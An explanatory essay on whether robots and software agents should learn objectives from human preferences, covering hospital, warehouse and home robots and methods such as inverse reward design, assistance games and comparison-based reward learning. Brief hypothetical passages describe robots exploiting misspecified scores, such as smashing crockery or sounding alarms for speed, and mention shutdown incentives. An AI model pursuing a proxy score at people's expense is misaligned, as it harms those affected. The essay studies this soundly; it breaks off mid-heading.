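# Should robots and autonomous agents in homes, hospitals and workplaces learn their behaviour from human preferences?

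## Where robots and autonomous agents work, and what determines their behaviour

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. The term covers robots, which act on the physical world, and software agents, which act through other programs. A software agent might read a request, look up records, send messages and change files until it finishes or cannot continue. Most industrial robots still work behind cages, away from people. Newer robots share rooms with patients, nurses, warehouse staff and families, who did not design them and do not all want the same thing from them. One school of thought holds that these robots should learn what to do, when nobody is instructing them, from the preferences of the people around them.

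### Machines at work and machines on order

The strongest example is Moxi, a wheeled hospital delivery robot made by the Texas company Diligent Robotics. At Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, it collects lab samples from a patient's room, drops off toiletries, calls a lift and goes to the supply room for its next errand, as CBS News reported in *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries* (2026). Cedars-Sinai has three Moxi robots and 900 beds, while a 528-bed hospital in Rochester, New York, has eight. Such errands are dull and frequent. PYMNTS, in *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (2026), described a medical assistant at an Indiana cancer centre who used to make 10 to 15 trips a day just to carry specimens.

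Early in 2026 Diligent said 25 hospitals had a Moxi. Serve Robotics, a delivery-robot company, bought Diligent that year, and Serve's chief executive gave the number as 27 on its third-quarter results call, according to Benzinga's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In August Diligent Robotics (2026) began rolling out Moxi 2.0, which has ten times the onboard computing power and can operate for up to 18 hours a day. An executive at Children's Hospital Los Angeles said the hospital's robots had made more than 40,000 deliveries and saved over 16,000 hours of staff time, or about 24 minutes a delivery. Those figures come from the maker's own press release and deserve some caution, but the robots are plainly in use. Moxi might also carry medicines to and from automated dispensing cabinets, though BD (2026), which makes the cabinets, called its December demonstration exploratory.

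Plans for warehouses involve more robots, but fewer are in use. On 12 November 2026 GXO, a logistics company that runs warehouses for other firms, signed an agreement with Apptronik, the Texas maker of a humanoid robot named Apollo. According to *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026), expanded trials will begin in 2027, a first deployment in North America will follow late that year, and up to 1,000 robots may follow over four years if the trials succeed. The German investor article *GXO Logistics Aktie* (2026) reports that the agreement is a letter of intent and that GXO had ordered none of the robots as of 4 December. Apollo's only work so far was a pilot in early 2026, in which it picked small consumer goods on its own.

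GXO does regularly use a humanoid from a different maker. Digit, a two-legged robot, has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic carrying crates) at a GXO site in Georgia since June 2024, according to its manufacturer, Agility Robotics (2026). That is roughly 120 a day. GXO plans to put Digit into two more sites in early 2027. The field is still small. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), which analyses Agility's filings as a newly listed company, reports three robots at Agility's flagship customer and revenue of $174,362 for the first half of 2026. It also quotes an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 but only a few thousand actually work. He said most of the others provide entertainment.

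Homes are further behind, although a robot for them is on sale. In October 2025, 1X opened pre-orders for NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid 168 centimetres tall. It costs $20,000 and still needs help, according to Merritt (2026) in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*. 1X has since started production at a factory in Hayward, California, but The Next Web reported in *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* that the robots were going to internal testing before any went to customers. heise online, in *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, put the first private deliveries at the end of 2026. 1X told customers in *NEO Factory* that some would receive their robot within the year and others later. The first owners will get a machine that does only basic chores alone, while a 1X employee steers it remotely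 through the rest, as the Czech site SMARTmania explained in *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*.

Software agents have no body, and the people they affect may never see them at work. Like a robot in a corridor, a software agent makes decisions on somebody's behalf that often affect someone else. For example, an agent might handle a refund request by reading the complaint, checking the order and issuing the payment.

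### Four ways to fix what a machine does

Each of these systems follows a policy, a rule that determines what the machine does next based on what it observes, and which is usually a trained neural network. Engineers have four main ways to create a policy, and a single household chore can show how they differ.

Suppose a robot has to clear a table after dinner. The table holds ten objects: four plates, three glasses (one of them half full, because its owner has gone to answer the phone), a dish of leftovers, a letter and a child's half-finished jigsaw puzzle.

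**A programmed procedure** is a set of steps that a person writes down. Digit's work at GXO follows one at the level of the whole job. According to GXO (2024), staff map the building and define the workflow, and Agility's software then coordinates the sequence as the robot takes totes from other machines and places them on conveyors. For the table, the procedure might send plates and glasses to the dishwasher, food to the fridge and paper to the recycling, and leave everything else alone. One advantage is that anyone can read these rules before the robot moves. But a robot following them would also put the letter in the recycling and pour away a drink that somebody wanted. It would leave the puzzle alone only because somebody thought to include the last rule. A procedure has no specific instructions for cases its author did not foresee, and new ones come up at the dinner table every night.

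**An objective that a machine optimises.** Here nobody writes the steps. The designer writes an objective, also known as a reward function: the score that training is meant to make as high as possible. The machine tries many ways of acting, usually in simulation, and training shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. In symbols, training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

J(π) = E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

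where R is the score for taking action a in situation s at time t, the sum runs over the whole task, and E stands for the average over the ways the task might unfold.

The designer might award one point for each object that leaves the table and subtract 0.01 points per second to discourage delay. Carrying the ten objects to the kitchen one at a time, at 20 seconds each, earns 10 − 2 = 8 points. Sweeping everything into a bin bag takes 15 seconds and earns more, at 10 − 0.15 = 9.85 points. The broken crockery is a side effect, meaning a change the machine makes to its surroundings that its objective neither requires nor penalises.

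The designer can fix this by subtracting two points for each broken item. If the bag breaks all eight pieces of crockery, its score falls to −6.15, and careful carrying scores highest again. But the objective still ranks a careful robot that takes the puzzle apart above one that leaves it alone. A robot that removes all ten objects scores 8, while one that leaves the letter and the puzzle where they are moves eight objects in 160 seconds and scores 8 − 1.6 = 6.4. The designer could add a fourth term to protect the puzzle, but would then need a fifth for the half-full glass.

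**Imitation of demonstrations.** A machine can learn a task from demonstrations, which are examples of a person doing it. The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) describes a factory robot that starts every job under an operator's control. The system records each run and learns from the recordings until the robot can do the work itself, which the company says typically happens within a month. The operator stands by for anything new. People can also demonstrate a task without steering the robot. ROBOTERA (2026), a Chinese maker of robot hands, reports a method in which people wear a hand exoskeleton that records their movements and the force at their fingertips as they handle real objects. A robot with matching hands then repeats the task.

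Behavioural cloning, the mathematically simplest method, chooses the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. It maximises Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ), where oᵢ is what the machine observed at moment i and aᵢ is what the demonstrator did. The formula contains no score for a cleared table, so it doesn't reward putting everything in the bin bag. However, the recordings don't include the demonstrator's reasons. If a resident clears the table on twenty evenings, putting a bill on her desk and an advertising leaflet in the recycling, the data contain only two flat pieces of paper that went to different places. If there was no puzzle on the table on any of those evenings, the policy will handle one according to whatever pattern fitted the other objects. The choice of demonstrator also matters, because an operator employed by the maker may clear tables in a way that nobody in this house would.

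**Instructions to a general-purpose model.** The resident says "clear the table" and a model trained on a wide range of material works out the rest. In robotics this is usually a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. Most current software agents are built on language models that take instructions in much the same way. Such a model may well leave the puzzle alone, since its training data contain a great deal about how people treat each other's things. None of the other three methods can offer as much from three words. But the instruction does not mention the puzzle, the letter or the glass, so the model fills the gap with a guess about what is usual. Nobody in the house chose that guess, and nobody can read it in advance. An office worker who asks a software agent to "clean up the old customer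 files" depends on the same kind of guess about the word "old".

Real machines mix the four methods. NEO takes its chores by voice or through an app, and 1X claims that a learned world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop, generates its movements. Sessions with a human operator supply demonstrations. NEO is also subject to written rules. 1X has blocked cooking outright for the first owners, and The Robot Report notes that the robot will keep out of any zone the owner declares off limits. In practice, then, people usually disagree about which method should prevail when they conflict, and about whose wishes the methods should reflect.

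### Preferences, and the wrong task done well

A preference is a person's ranking of one way of behaving above another, whether stated or shown in what the person does. The child ranks a slow robot that leaves the puzzle above a fast one that clears it. Her father, with guests arriving at eight, may rank them the other way. A machine's objective can differ from people's preferences, and it is misspecified when it omits or distorts something the people concerned care about. The table-clearing score is misspecified even after its repair, because it gives 8 points to an outcome that the child ranks below the one worth 6.4. The same numbers might have been perfectly good if only her father's wishes had counted.

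The same issue arises with Moxi in hospital corridors. Andrea Thomaz, the founder of Diligent Robotics, said that the first version often had to move conservatively among people, carts and doors, and that the new one can move with more confidence. A pharmacist waiting for a delivery and a patient walking with a drip stand could reasonably disagree about how confidently it should move. Some staff preferences did influence the new design, as the company redesigned the handles after hearing from nurses and pharmacy teams. Diligent also trains its model on the experience of the whole fleet, with the stated aims of improving navigation, task completion and recovery from unusual situations. This training can make a robot better at deliveries without teaching it more about what the people in the corridor would like.

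Failing at a task and succeeding at the wrong task therefore need separate treatment. A robot that drops a plate on the way to the sink has failed. Its score is low, everyone agrees that the result is bad, and more practice or a better gripper should help. A robot that carries all ten objects to the kitchen undamaged, including the child's puzzle, gets a high score but upsets the child, and more practice will only make it take puzzles apart faster. The distinction is less clear for imitation and spoken instructions, where there may be no score. The nearest equivalent is to ask whether the machine did what the demonstrations or the words, taken at face value, called for.

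Published performance figures mostly capture task failures, such as dropping a plate. Serve's chief executive told investors that the company's pavement robots complete 99.9% of deliveries, but a delivery would still count as complete if the robot forced a wheelchair user off the kerb on the way. GXO and Apptronik plan to judge Apollo against productivity, safety and operational targets that they agree between themselves, and those targets will cover this kind of harm only to the extent that the companies include it.

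There are five competing views on what should determine a machine's behaviour. Advocates of preference learning argue that nobody can list in advance every object and situation a machine will encounter, so it should estimate its objective from what people choose, demonstrate and correct. Safety engineers start from written requirements and physical limits, which apply regardless of what the people present prefer. Proponents of general-purpose models expect a machine that knows enough about ordinary life to understand plain instructions and need little else. Others would leave doubtful decisions to a person and have the machine ask, wait or hand over control. The last group rejects individual preferences as the standard and holds that a robot on a hospital ward should follow the norms of nursing and of decent conduct among strangers, even when the person next to it would prefer something else.

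## The argument for learning objectives from people

The best-known case for learning from preferences comes from three computer scientists who worked together at the University of California, Berkeley: Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. They begin with an ordinary engineering worry, that objectives come out incomplete, and end with an unusual design: a machine that never treats its objective as settled. The argument runs roughly as follows:

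1. Everyday settings carry many requirements that nobody states.
2. Designers cannot list them all in advance.
3. A machine that optimises a score will sacrifice whatever the score leaves out.
4. People's behaviour reveals much of what the score left out.
5. So the machine should learn its objective from people, and stay uncertain about it while it works.

### Requirements that nobody states

Russell likes to illustrate unstated requirements with a household robot that is minding hungry children. The fridge is empty, and the robot notices the family cat. According to Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)*, he told his audience that a robot must understand the balance between nutritional value and sentimental value. Parents wouldn't think to forbid cooking the cat, because human babysitters already know not to do it.

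Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues that the standard model of AI, in which people define a fixed objective for the machine to pursue, is flawed. The model works for chess, where the rules define winning and nothing else on the board matters. He sees very little chance of specifying an objective completely and correctly outside such artificial settings. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the designer to someone drafting a contract, who must also turn intentions into terms for another party to act on. Contracts routinely leave things out because drafters make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking of everything takes too much effort. Designers of objectives also make mistakes, and they struggle to measure some of the things people value.

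It is plausible that the true objective is too complex to write down exactly, but the formal work assumes this and doesn't prove it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a 2026 paper on proxy objectives, takes it as a starting point. The assumption seems right for a family home but is less obvious for a fenced-off conveyor in a warehouse, where a patient engineer might come close to listing everything that matters.

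### When an omission becomes costly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when an incomplete objective causes harm. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person can name only some of these attributes, and the robot maximises a score based only on those. If the robot settles into a final state, every unnamed attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could reduce an unnamed attribute further to improve a named one.

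For example, a hospital delivery robot might have 10 units of effort to divide between speed, s, and quiet, q. The true value to the people on the ward is √s + √q, so they gain most from the first few units of each. The robot starts out slow and quiet, and its designer tells it to maximise speed.

| Speed, quiet | True value | Score (speed only) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | 4.00 | 1 |
| (5, 5) | 4.47 | 5 |
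| (7, 3) | 4.38 | 7 |
| (10, 0) | 3.16 | 10 |

Pursuing the incomplete objective helps the ward at first, with every extra unit of speed bringing a gain until the split reaches (5, 5), the best available. Stopping at (7, 3) loses only 0.09 of that value. But the score keeps rising until (10, 0), where the ward is worse off than it was with the slow robot.

The loss here cannot exceed 4.47 − 3.16 = 1.31, because quiet cannot fall below zero, the level at which the robot makes no effort to be quiet. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers worlds where the neglected attribute can keep falling. Suppose the robot can also gain speed by making noise, for example by sounding an alarm to clear the corridor. Each unit of quiet below zero frees another unit for speed and carries a one-point penalty in the true value. At q = −20 the robot has 30 units of speed, and the true value is √30 − 20, or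 about −14.5. At q = −100 it is about −89.5, and the loss keeps growing without limit unless something limits the noise.

The theorem has two conditions. First, for any level of value u, the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded in every direction. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or something bad. Second, at least one attribute left out of the score must have a low enough floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, when both conditions hold, fully optimising any incomplete score leaves the person below u, whatever the optimisation method. For any u, however terrible, some floor is low enough to make this happen.

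The argument depends on the compactness condition. If the ward valued speed and quiet at a constant one-for-one rate, so that the true value was s + q, the robot could trade quiet for speed forever and the total would stay at 10. Omitting quiet from the objective would then do no harm. Omission does harm when a trade-off gets worse the further it goes, and most people see most trade-offs this way.

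A real hospital delivery robot has a top speed and a loudspeaker of limited power, so it resembles the bounded example more than the unbounded one. In its meta-review, NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, raised a concern about whether the results apply to current real-world settings. Still, a bounded loss can be large, such as when a robot knocks a patient over and breaks their hip.

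Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found ways to avoid this loss. The robot can hold every unnamed attribute constant, but it must then avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has given it. Alternatively, the person can keep changing the objective. At (1, 9), a little more speed is worth about 0.50 per unit and a little more quiet about 0.17, so "go faster" is a safe instruction. At (7, 3), the values are 0.19 and 0.29, so the person should switch to "be quieter". They prove that repeating this gives steady improvement as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts.

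This supports revising a robot's objectives in light of what people want, but does not by itself support having the robot learn them. The model would apply equally well if a ward manager rewrote the robot's objectives by hand every morning.

### Why the machine should learn, and stay uncertain

The case for learning rests on how much people reveal about their preferences without being asked. A father who carries plates around his daughter's half-finished jigsaw shows that the puzzle matters, even if he never mentions it. Russell writes in Scientific American that machines can also learn from the vast written and filmed record of what people do and how others react.

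He sets out the resulting design as three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

A robot's uncertainty about what people want matters because it may get further evidence. Russell concedes that uncertainty would make no difference if the machine could never learn more, because it could then act on the average of the possible objectives. Suppose a robot clearing the dinner table finds a puzzle there, and estimates a 70% chance that it may clear the puzzle away and a 30% chance that it must leave it. Clearing it earns 1 point if that is allowed and loses 10 if it isn't, while leaving it earns nothing. Clearing is then worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 points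 on average. If the robot loses 0.1 points for bothering somebody with a question, asking first is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.6, which is better than either clearing the puzzle without asking or leaving it. A robot that was certain it could clear the puzzle would have no reason to ask. The same reasoning leads to Russell's claim that an uncertain robot never has an incentive to stop people from switching it off.

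Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) expressed this idea mathematically in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They built on inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that infers a person's objective from their behaviour, but saw two flaws in using it directly. First, the robot would adopt the person's objective as its own. If it learned that people want coffee in the morning, it would try to get coffee for itself, which nobody wants. Second, the older method assumes that people act as if no robot were watching, but someone who wants the robot's help will try to teach it.

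Their alternative is a game with two players, a person and a robot. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions. A reward function R(state, person's action, robot's action; θ) scores every step, where θ represents what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values, which it updates as it watches. Both players receive the same score, the person's, so both gain when the person teaches and the robot learns, although nobody has programmed either behaviour. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

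The paper's office-supplies example shows that an expert's best work is not always the best demonstration. A person makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Say she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumed she was working this way would conclude that she much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot responds with 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn objectives, using programs in place of people. Demonstrations chosen to teach left the robot with better estimates of the objective than expert ones did.

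Solving such games is hard. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and their co-authors simplified the problem so that the robot needs to track only the state of the world and its own current estimate of θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game. These algorithms guarantee about 63% of the value of the best joint strategy in the long run, and the paper proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

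For homes and hospitals, the assumptions are a bigger problem than the computing. The optimal solution requires the person and the robot to agree in advance on how to interpret each other's actions, and the 2016 paper calls programming both of them to do so "clearly infeasible in reality". *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes that both players know the robot's starting probabilities, which no resident has ever seen. The basic game also includes only one person. Russell's list of open problems includes what a machine should do when its actions affect several people, as with the child and her father.

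### The written objective as evidence

Engineers will go on writing objectives, whatever theorists advise. Inverse reward design accepts this and changes how the robot reads what they write. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written score as evidence about the intended one, to be read in the light of the situations the designer had in mind. Their central assumption is that

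P(written score | intended score, test setting) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is how good the resulting behaviour is, judged by the intended score in that test setting, and β is how competent the robot takes the designer to be. In words, designers tend to write scores that worked when they tried them. The robot then runs the formula backwards with Bayes' rule to find which intentions could have led to the score it received.

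The test was a grid world called Lavaland. An imaginary engineer, Alice, wants her robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a score to reward this and tries it on maps that contain only dirt and grass. The robot is then given a map that is 5% lava. A robot that follows the score literally may drive straight into the lava, because Alice never penalised it. Inverse reward design notes that a score with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced identical behaviour on Alice's maps, so she may well have meant that one. A robot using the paper's method considers the scores Alice could plausibly have meant and picks the route that does best under the worst case, which takes it around the lava.

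The robot using inverse reward design avoided lava even when the researchers removed the label "lava" and gave it only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. Both robots did worse when Alice's score relied on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target. Inverse reward design had a harder inference to make because the behaviour it had to explain was planned using the classifier's labels, which are not a simple weighted sum of the sensor readings. It also had to estimate how uncertain to be at the same time.

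In the dinner-table example, the designer who awarded a point for every object removed had presumably tested the score on evenings without a jigsaw. A score that protects jigsaws would have worked just as well on those evenings, so the robot leaves the puzzle alone. Unfortunately, it also leaves the new salad bowl. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot cautious enough to avoid lava would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and they suggest using the robot's uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to several written scores, one for each test setting, so the designer doesn't have to find a single score that works everywhere. The Lavaland designers were simulated, so the experiments cannot show whether real engineers make the mistakes assumed in the formula.

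### When people misjudge the machine

In the cases so far, the designer has forgotten something about the world. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) points out that people also make mistakes because they misjudge what the machine can do or how it will respond to a score. Suppose a nurse asks a robot for the fastest possible deliveries, believing that it can only use the service corridor. In fact it can open the ward doors, and the fastest route runs past sleeping patients. She saw no reason to rule out that route, because people don't prohibit what they think is impossible. The paper gives the example of a robot jumping onto a table.

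They define an objective as misspecified when the robot's best way of pursuing it breaks at least one of the user's expectations about where the robot will and won't go. They then argue that there may be no "true" objective to recover. In their example, a supervisor wants a robot to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but she has mixed up which switch does what, so any objective that looks right to her rewards pressing the wrong one. They conclude that this rules out inverse reward design, which searches for one objective that fits both the setting as the designer imagines it and the real setting.

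That conclusion is too strong, or at least the example doesn't support it. The example works only because the score depends on which switch the robot presses. If the supervisor could instead reward reaching the safe state, a robot that knew the wiring would press the correct switch, however confused she was. Still, to interpret an instruction correctly, a robot needs some idea of what the user thinks it can do.

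Mechergui and Sreedharan built a method on that idea. Their program works out which plans would be optimal if the user's beliefs about the robot were true. It marks states that none of those plans visit as possibly forbidden, and states that all of them visit as possibly required. The robot then looks for a plan that avoids the first group and visits every state in the second. If it cannot find one, it asks about particular states. In the nurse's hospital, it would take the service corridor if it could, and otherwise ask before entering the ward.

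Across five kinds of grid world, the method needed between 1.4 and about 14 questions on average and broke no expectations. A simplified version of inverse reward design broke between 0.9 and 6. The comparison favours the new method, because inverse reward design could not ask questions. A program answered every question correctly, and the researchers specified the user's beliefs about the robot instead of having to discover them. Finding out what a nurse believes about a robot is probably harder than the rest of the task.

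### Robots that only imitate

This argument assumes that the robot acts to maximise a score, which many current robots don't do. Embodied AI's factory robot, for example, learns from recordings of an operator. Behavioural cloning, which trains a robot on such recordings, maximises only the probability of the recorded actions, and a robot cannot raise that probability by making noise on a ward. If the demonstrators walked quietly past the beds, the robot will tend to move quietly too, without anyone having to specify quiet as an objective.

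This is a serious objection to the claim that whatever is left out gets sacrificed. Defenders of the claim can reply that the choice of demonstrations is then the specification. Somebody decides whose work to record, in which rooms and on which days, and can leave things out just as someone writing a score can. *Inverse Reward Design* gives this reply some formal support. One of its approximations converts a written score into imaginary demonstrations, with β setting their number, and learns from them as if a person had given them. On that view, a score and a set of recordings both describe good behaviour in the situations somebody thought of. If nobody does a jigsaw in twenty recorded evenings, the recordings give no more guidance about jigsaws than a score that never mentions them.

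The reply is right about omission, but it doesn't restore the claim about sacrifice. If human operators drive the hospital robot with splits of speed and quiet between (3, 7) and (7, 3), a robot that copies them well delivers a true value of at least 4.38. Even if the manufacturer keeps only the fastest recordings, the robot ends up near (7, 3), because nobody demonstrated anything worse. The speed optimiser goes to (10, 0), where the true value is 3.16. Copying people keeps a machine close to things that people do, which is very useful when nobody can list the requirements. This protection lasts only while the robot merely copies. If the manufacturer then trains it further against a score for delivery time, the robot can still move towards (10, 0).

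Imitation is also a way of learning from people, so it gives Russell's side much of what it wants. The remaining disagreement is over whether a machine should copy what people do or work out what they are trying to achieve. Copying is enough only when the robot and the demonstrator have the same abilities and face the same situations. The robot that could make 90 staples lost value by following the person's example, since she never had the option of making 50 of each. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) also rejects mimicry as a goal, because good cooperation may require the two partners to do entirely different tasks. A nurse who carries one sample to the laboratory by hand has not shown a robot with room for a dozen whether to leave at once or wait for eleven more. To decide, the robot needs some estimate of how much she minds the delay.

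## How a machine learns what a person prefers

A robot that has to weigh a nurse's impatience against an extra trip needs evidence of what she prefers. She can answer a question, push the robot's arm, do the job herself while the robot records it, or leave traces of her habits around the ward. Researchers have methods for using each of these, and nearly all the methods assume that people tend to choose what they prefer but sometimes make mistakes.

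### Comparisons

A comparison is a person's answer to the question which of two behaviours is better. Let R(A) and R(B) be the scores that her own objective would give to behaviours A and B. The standard model of her answer, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

If the two scores are equal, she is equally likely to pick either behaviour. As A's score rises further above B's, the probability that she picks A approaches 1. The number β describes how reliably her answers follow her preferences. At β = 0 she picks at random, while at a very high β she almost always picks the higher-scoring behaviour, even when the difference is small.

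Suppose a robot is carrying a cup of coffee past somebody's laptop. Path A is 2.0 metres long and avoids the laptop. Path B is only 1.5 metres long, but the cup spends one second above the keyboard. The robot assumes that the owner scores a path as

R = −length − w × seconds above the laptop

and it needs to learn w, which measures how much she worries about spills. To keep the arithmetic short, say that w is either 2 or 0, that the robot starts out treating the two as equally likely, and that β = 1.

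| If w is | Reward of A | Reward of B | Probability that she picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.0 | −3.5 | 0.82 |
| 0 | −2.0 | −1.5 | 0.38 |

She picks A. Bayes' rule gives more weight to the value of w that better predicted her answer, so the probability that w = 2 rises from 0.50 to 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.38) = 0.68. A second choice of A raises it to 0.82 and a third to 0.91, provided her answers are independent. If she picks A three times because she misread the picture of path B, the robot counts one mistake as three pieces of evidence.

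The answer can also change what the robot does, but only if she picks B. Before asking, the robot's average estimate of w is 1, so path B is worth −2.5 on average and the robot would already take path A. Had she picked B, the probability that w = 2 would have dropped to 0.23 and the average w to 0.45. Path B would then have been worth −1.95, slightly better than path A.

The result depends heavily on β, which the robot usually has to assume. Her first choice of A would have raised the probability to 0.93 with β = 5, but to only 0.55 with β = 0.2. A robot that assumes too high a β overestimates how carefully people answer and will become confident too soon.

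Real robots receive camera images, not a list of features such as "seconds above the laptop". Engineers can then train a neural network to produce the score R. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) is the foundational work on this method. Training adjusts the network to make the observed answers as probable as possible, which means minimising a loss equal to −log P(answer) summed over all the comparisons. With β = 1, a comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the network scores the preferred behaviour one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. The trained network is a reward model, an objective estimated from human feedback instead of written by hand.

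A neural network can represent almost any preference but needs a lot of data, while a weighted sum of known features needs little data but can represent only simple preferences. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Kochenderfer and Sadigh (2020) compromise by using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar behaviours have similar scores and estimates how uncertain each score is.

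### Choosing the next question

People have limited patience for comparing robot behaviours, so it helps to ask informative questions. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for choosing them. The program keeps a sample of objectives that the person might have. For each possible question, it calculates how much of the probability each answer would rule out, then asks the question whose less informative answer rules out the most. It also designs the two behaviours that the person compares, instead of picking them from a fixed list.

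In the cup example, the robot would learn nothing by asking about two paths that both avoid the laptop, because both values of w predict the same answer. The original question is better, since choosing A changes the probability that w = 2 by 0.18 and choosing B changes it by 0.27. If the robot lengthens path A to 2.5 metres, either answer changes the probability by 0.23, so the smaller change rises from 0.18 to 0.23. But if path A is 5 metres long, the owner will probably choose B whatever she thinks about spills, and that answer would lower the probability only from 0.50 to 0.46.

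A good question should also be easy to answer, which is the subject of *Asking Easy Questions* (2019). Ideally, the robot cannot predict the answer but the person can easily give it. Suppose path A is again 2.0 metres long, but path B now keeps the cup above the laptop for three seconds. An owner with w = 2 would choose A more than 99% of the time, so a choice of B would almost rule out w = 2.

When each question depends on the last answer, the person has to wait while the program computes the next one, and several people cannot easily answer at once. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik and Sadigh (2024) address this by choosing questions in batches. One of their methods uses a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours sets whose members differ from each other, which helps keep near-identical questions out of the same batch.

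Even with well-chosen questions, a robot cannot learn a preference that depends on a feature it does not consider. A robot that considers only path length and time above the laptop might ask hundreds of questions without learning that the owner also wants it to keep away from a sleeping baby.

### Corrections

If the cup is already above the laptop, the owner won't wait for a question. She'll push the arm away. An ordinary robot controller treats the push as a disturbance and returns to the planned path as soon as she lets go. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treat it as evidence that the robot had the wrong objective. Their later paper, *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), takes its title from that idea. The method works as follows:

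1. The robot follows the best path under its current weights, which say how heavily to penalise each feature.
2. The person pushes the arm. The robot bends the rest of its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, as a guess at the path she wanted.
3. The robot measures how the features differ between the bent path and the old one.
4. It updates each weight: new weight = old weight − α × (feature on the bent path − feature on the old path), where α sets how strongly it reacts.
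5. It plans a new path with the new weights and carries on.

This rule approximates Bayes' rule for a person who wants a better path but doesn't want to push harder than necessary.

Suppose the robot starts with w = 0, takes path B, and α = 0.3. The owner pushes it onto a route that is 1.8 metres long and spends no time above the laptop, one second less than before, so w rises from 0 to 0.3. Path B now costs 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.8, still less than path A's 2.0, so she has to push again on the next trip. That raises w to 0.6, and the robot switches to path A. A larger α would have made the second push unnecessary, but would also have made the robot overreact to accidental bumps.

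The push also made the route 0.3 metres longer. If the robot updates every weight, it will reduce its penalty on length by 0.09, as though she wanted longer routes. People can rarely change one thing about a moving arm without changing something else. In *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018), Bajcsy and her co-authors therefore had the robot update the weight of only one feature after each correction. This helps if the robot identifies the right feature. If she pushed the arm because the cup was tilting, and tilt isn't one of the robot's features, the robot will mistake the push for a preference about laptops.

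### Copying a demonstration or explaining it

The owner could also show the robot what to do by carrying the cup round the laptop herself, or by guiding the robot's arm. The robot can copy her movements, as in behavioural cloning, or use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the objective behind them. A common version of inverse reinforcement learning assumes that

P(path | w) = exp(β R(path; w)) / Σ exp(β R(other path; w))

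where the sum covers every path she could have taken, including the one she chose. If A and B are the only paths, this is exactly the comparison formula, so watching her take path A once also raises the probability that w = 2 to 0.68.

If somebody moves the laptop, a robot that has only copied her may still detour around its old position, unless its training included laptops in many positions. But a robot that has inferred a penalty for time spent above laptops will avoid the new position.

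But inference requires knowing what else she could have done. If a chair was blocking path B, she had to take path A whatever she thought about spills, and the robot should learn nothing about w. Inference can also pick the wrong reason. She may have been stepping around a power cable beside the laptop. A robot that copies her path still avoids the cable, but one that infers she was avoiding the laptop will walk over the cable once the laptop is gone. And for an arm with seven joints, the sum over all possible paths has so many terms that programs have to approximate it, whereas copying doesn't require the sum at all.

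Both approaches require a demonstration, but Kochenderfer and Sadigh note that people struggle to demonstrate tasks on robots with many joints and to rate a demonstration numerically. Comparisons avoid both problems because the person only has to watch and choose.

### What an unbroken vase reveals
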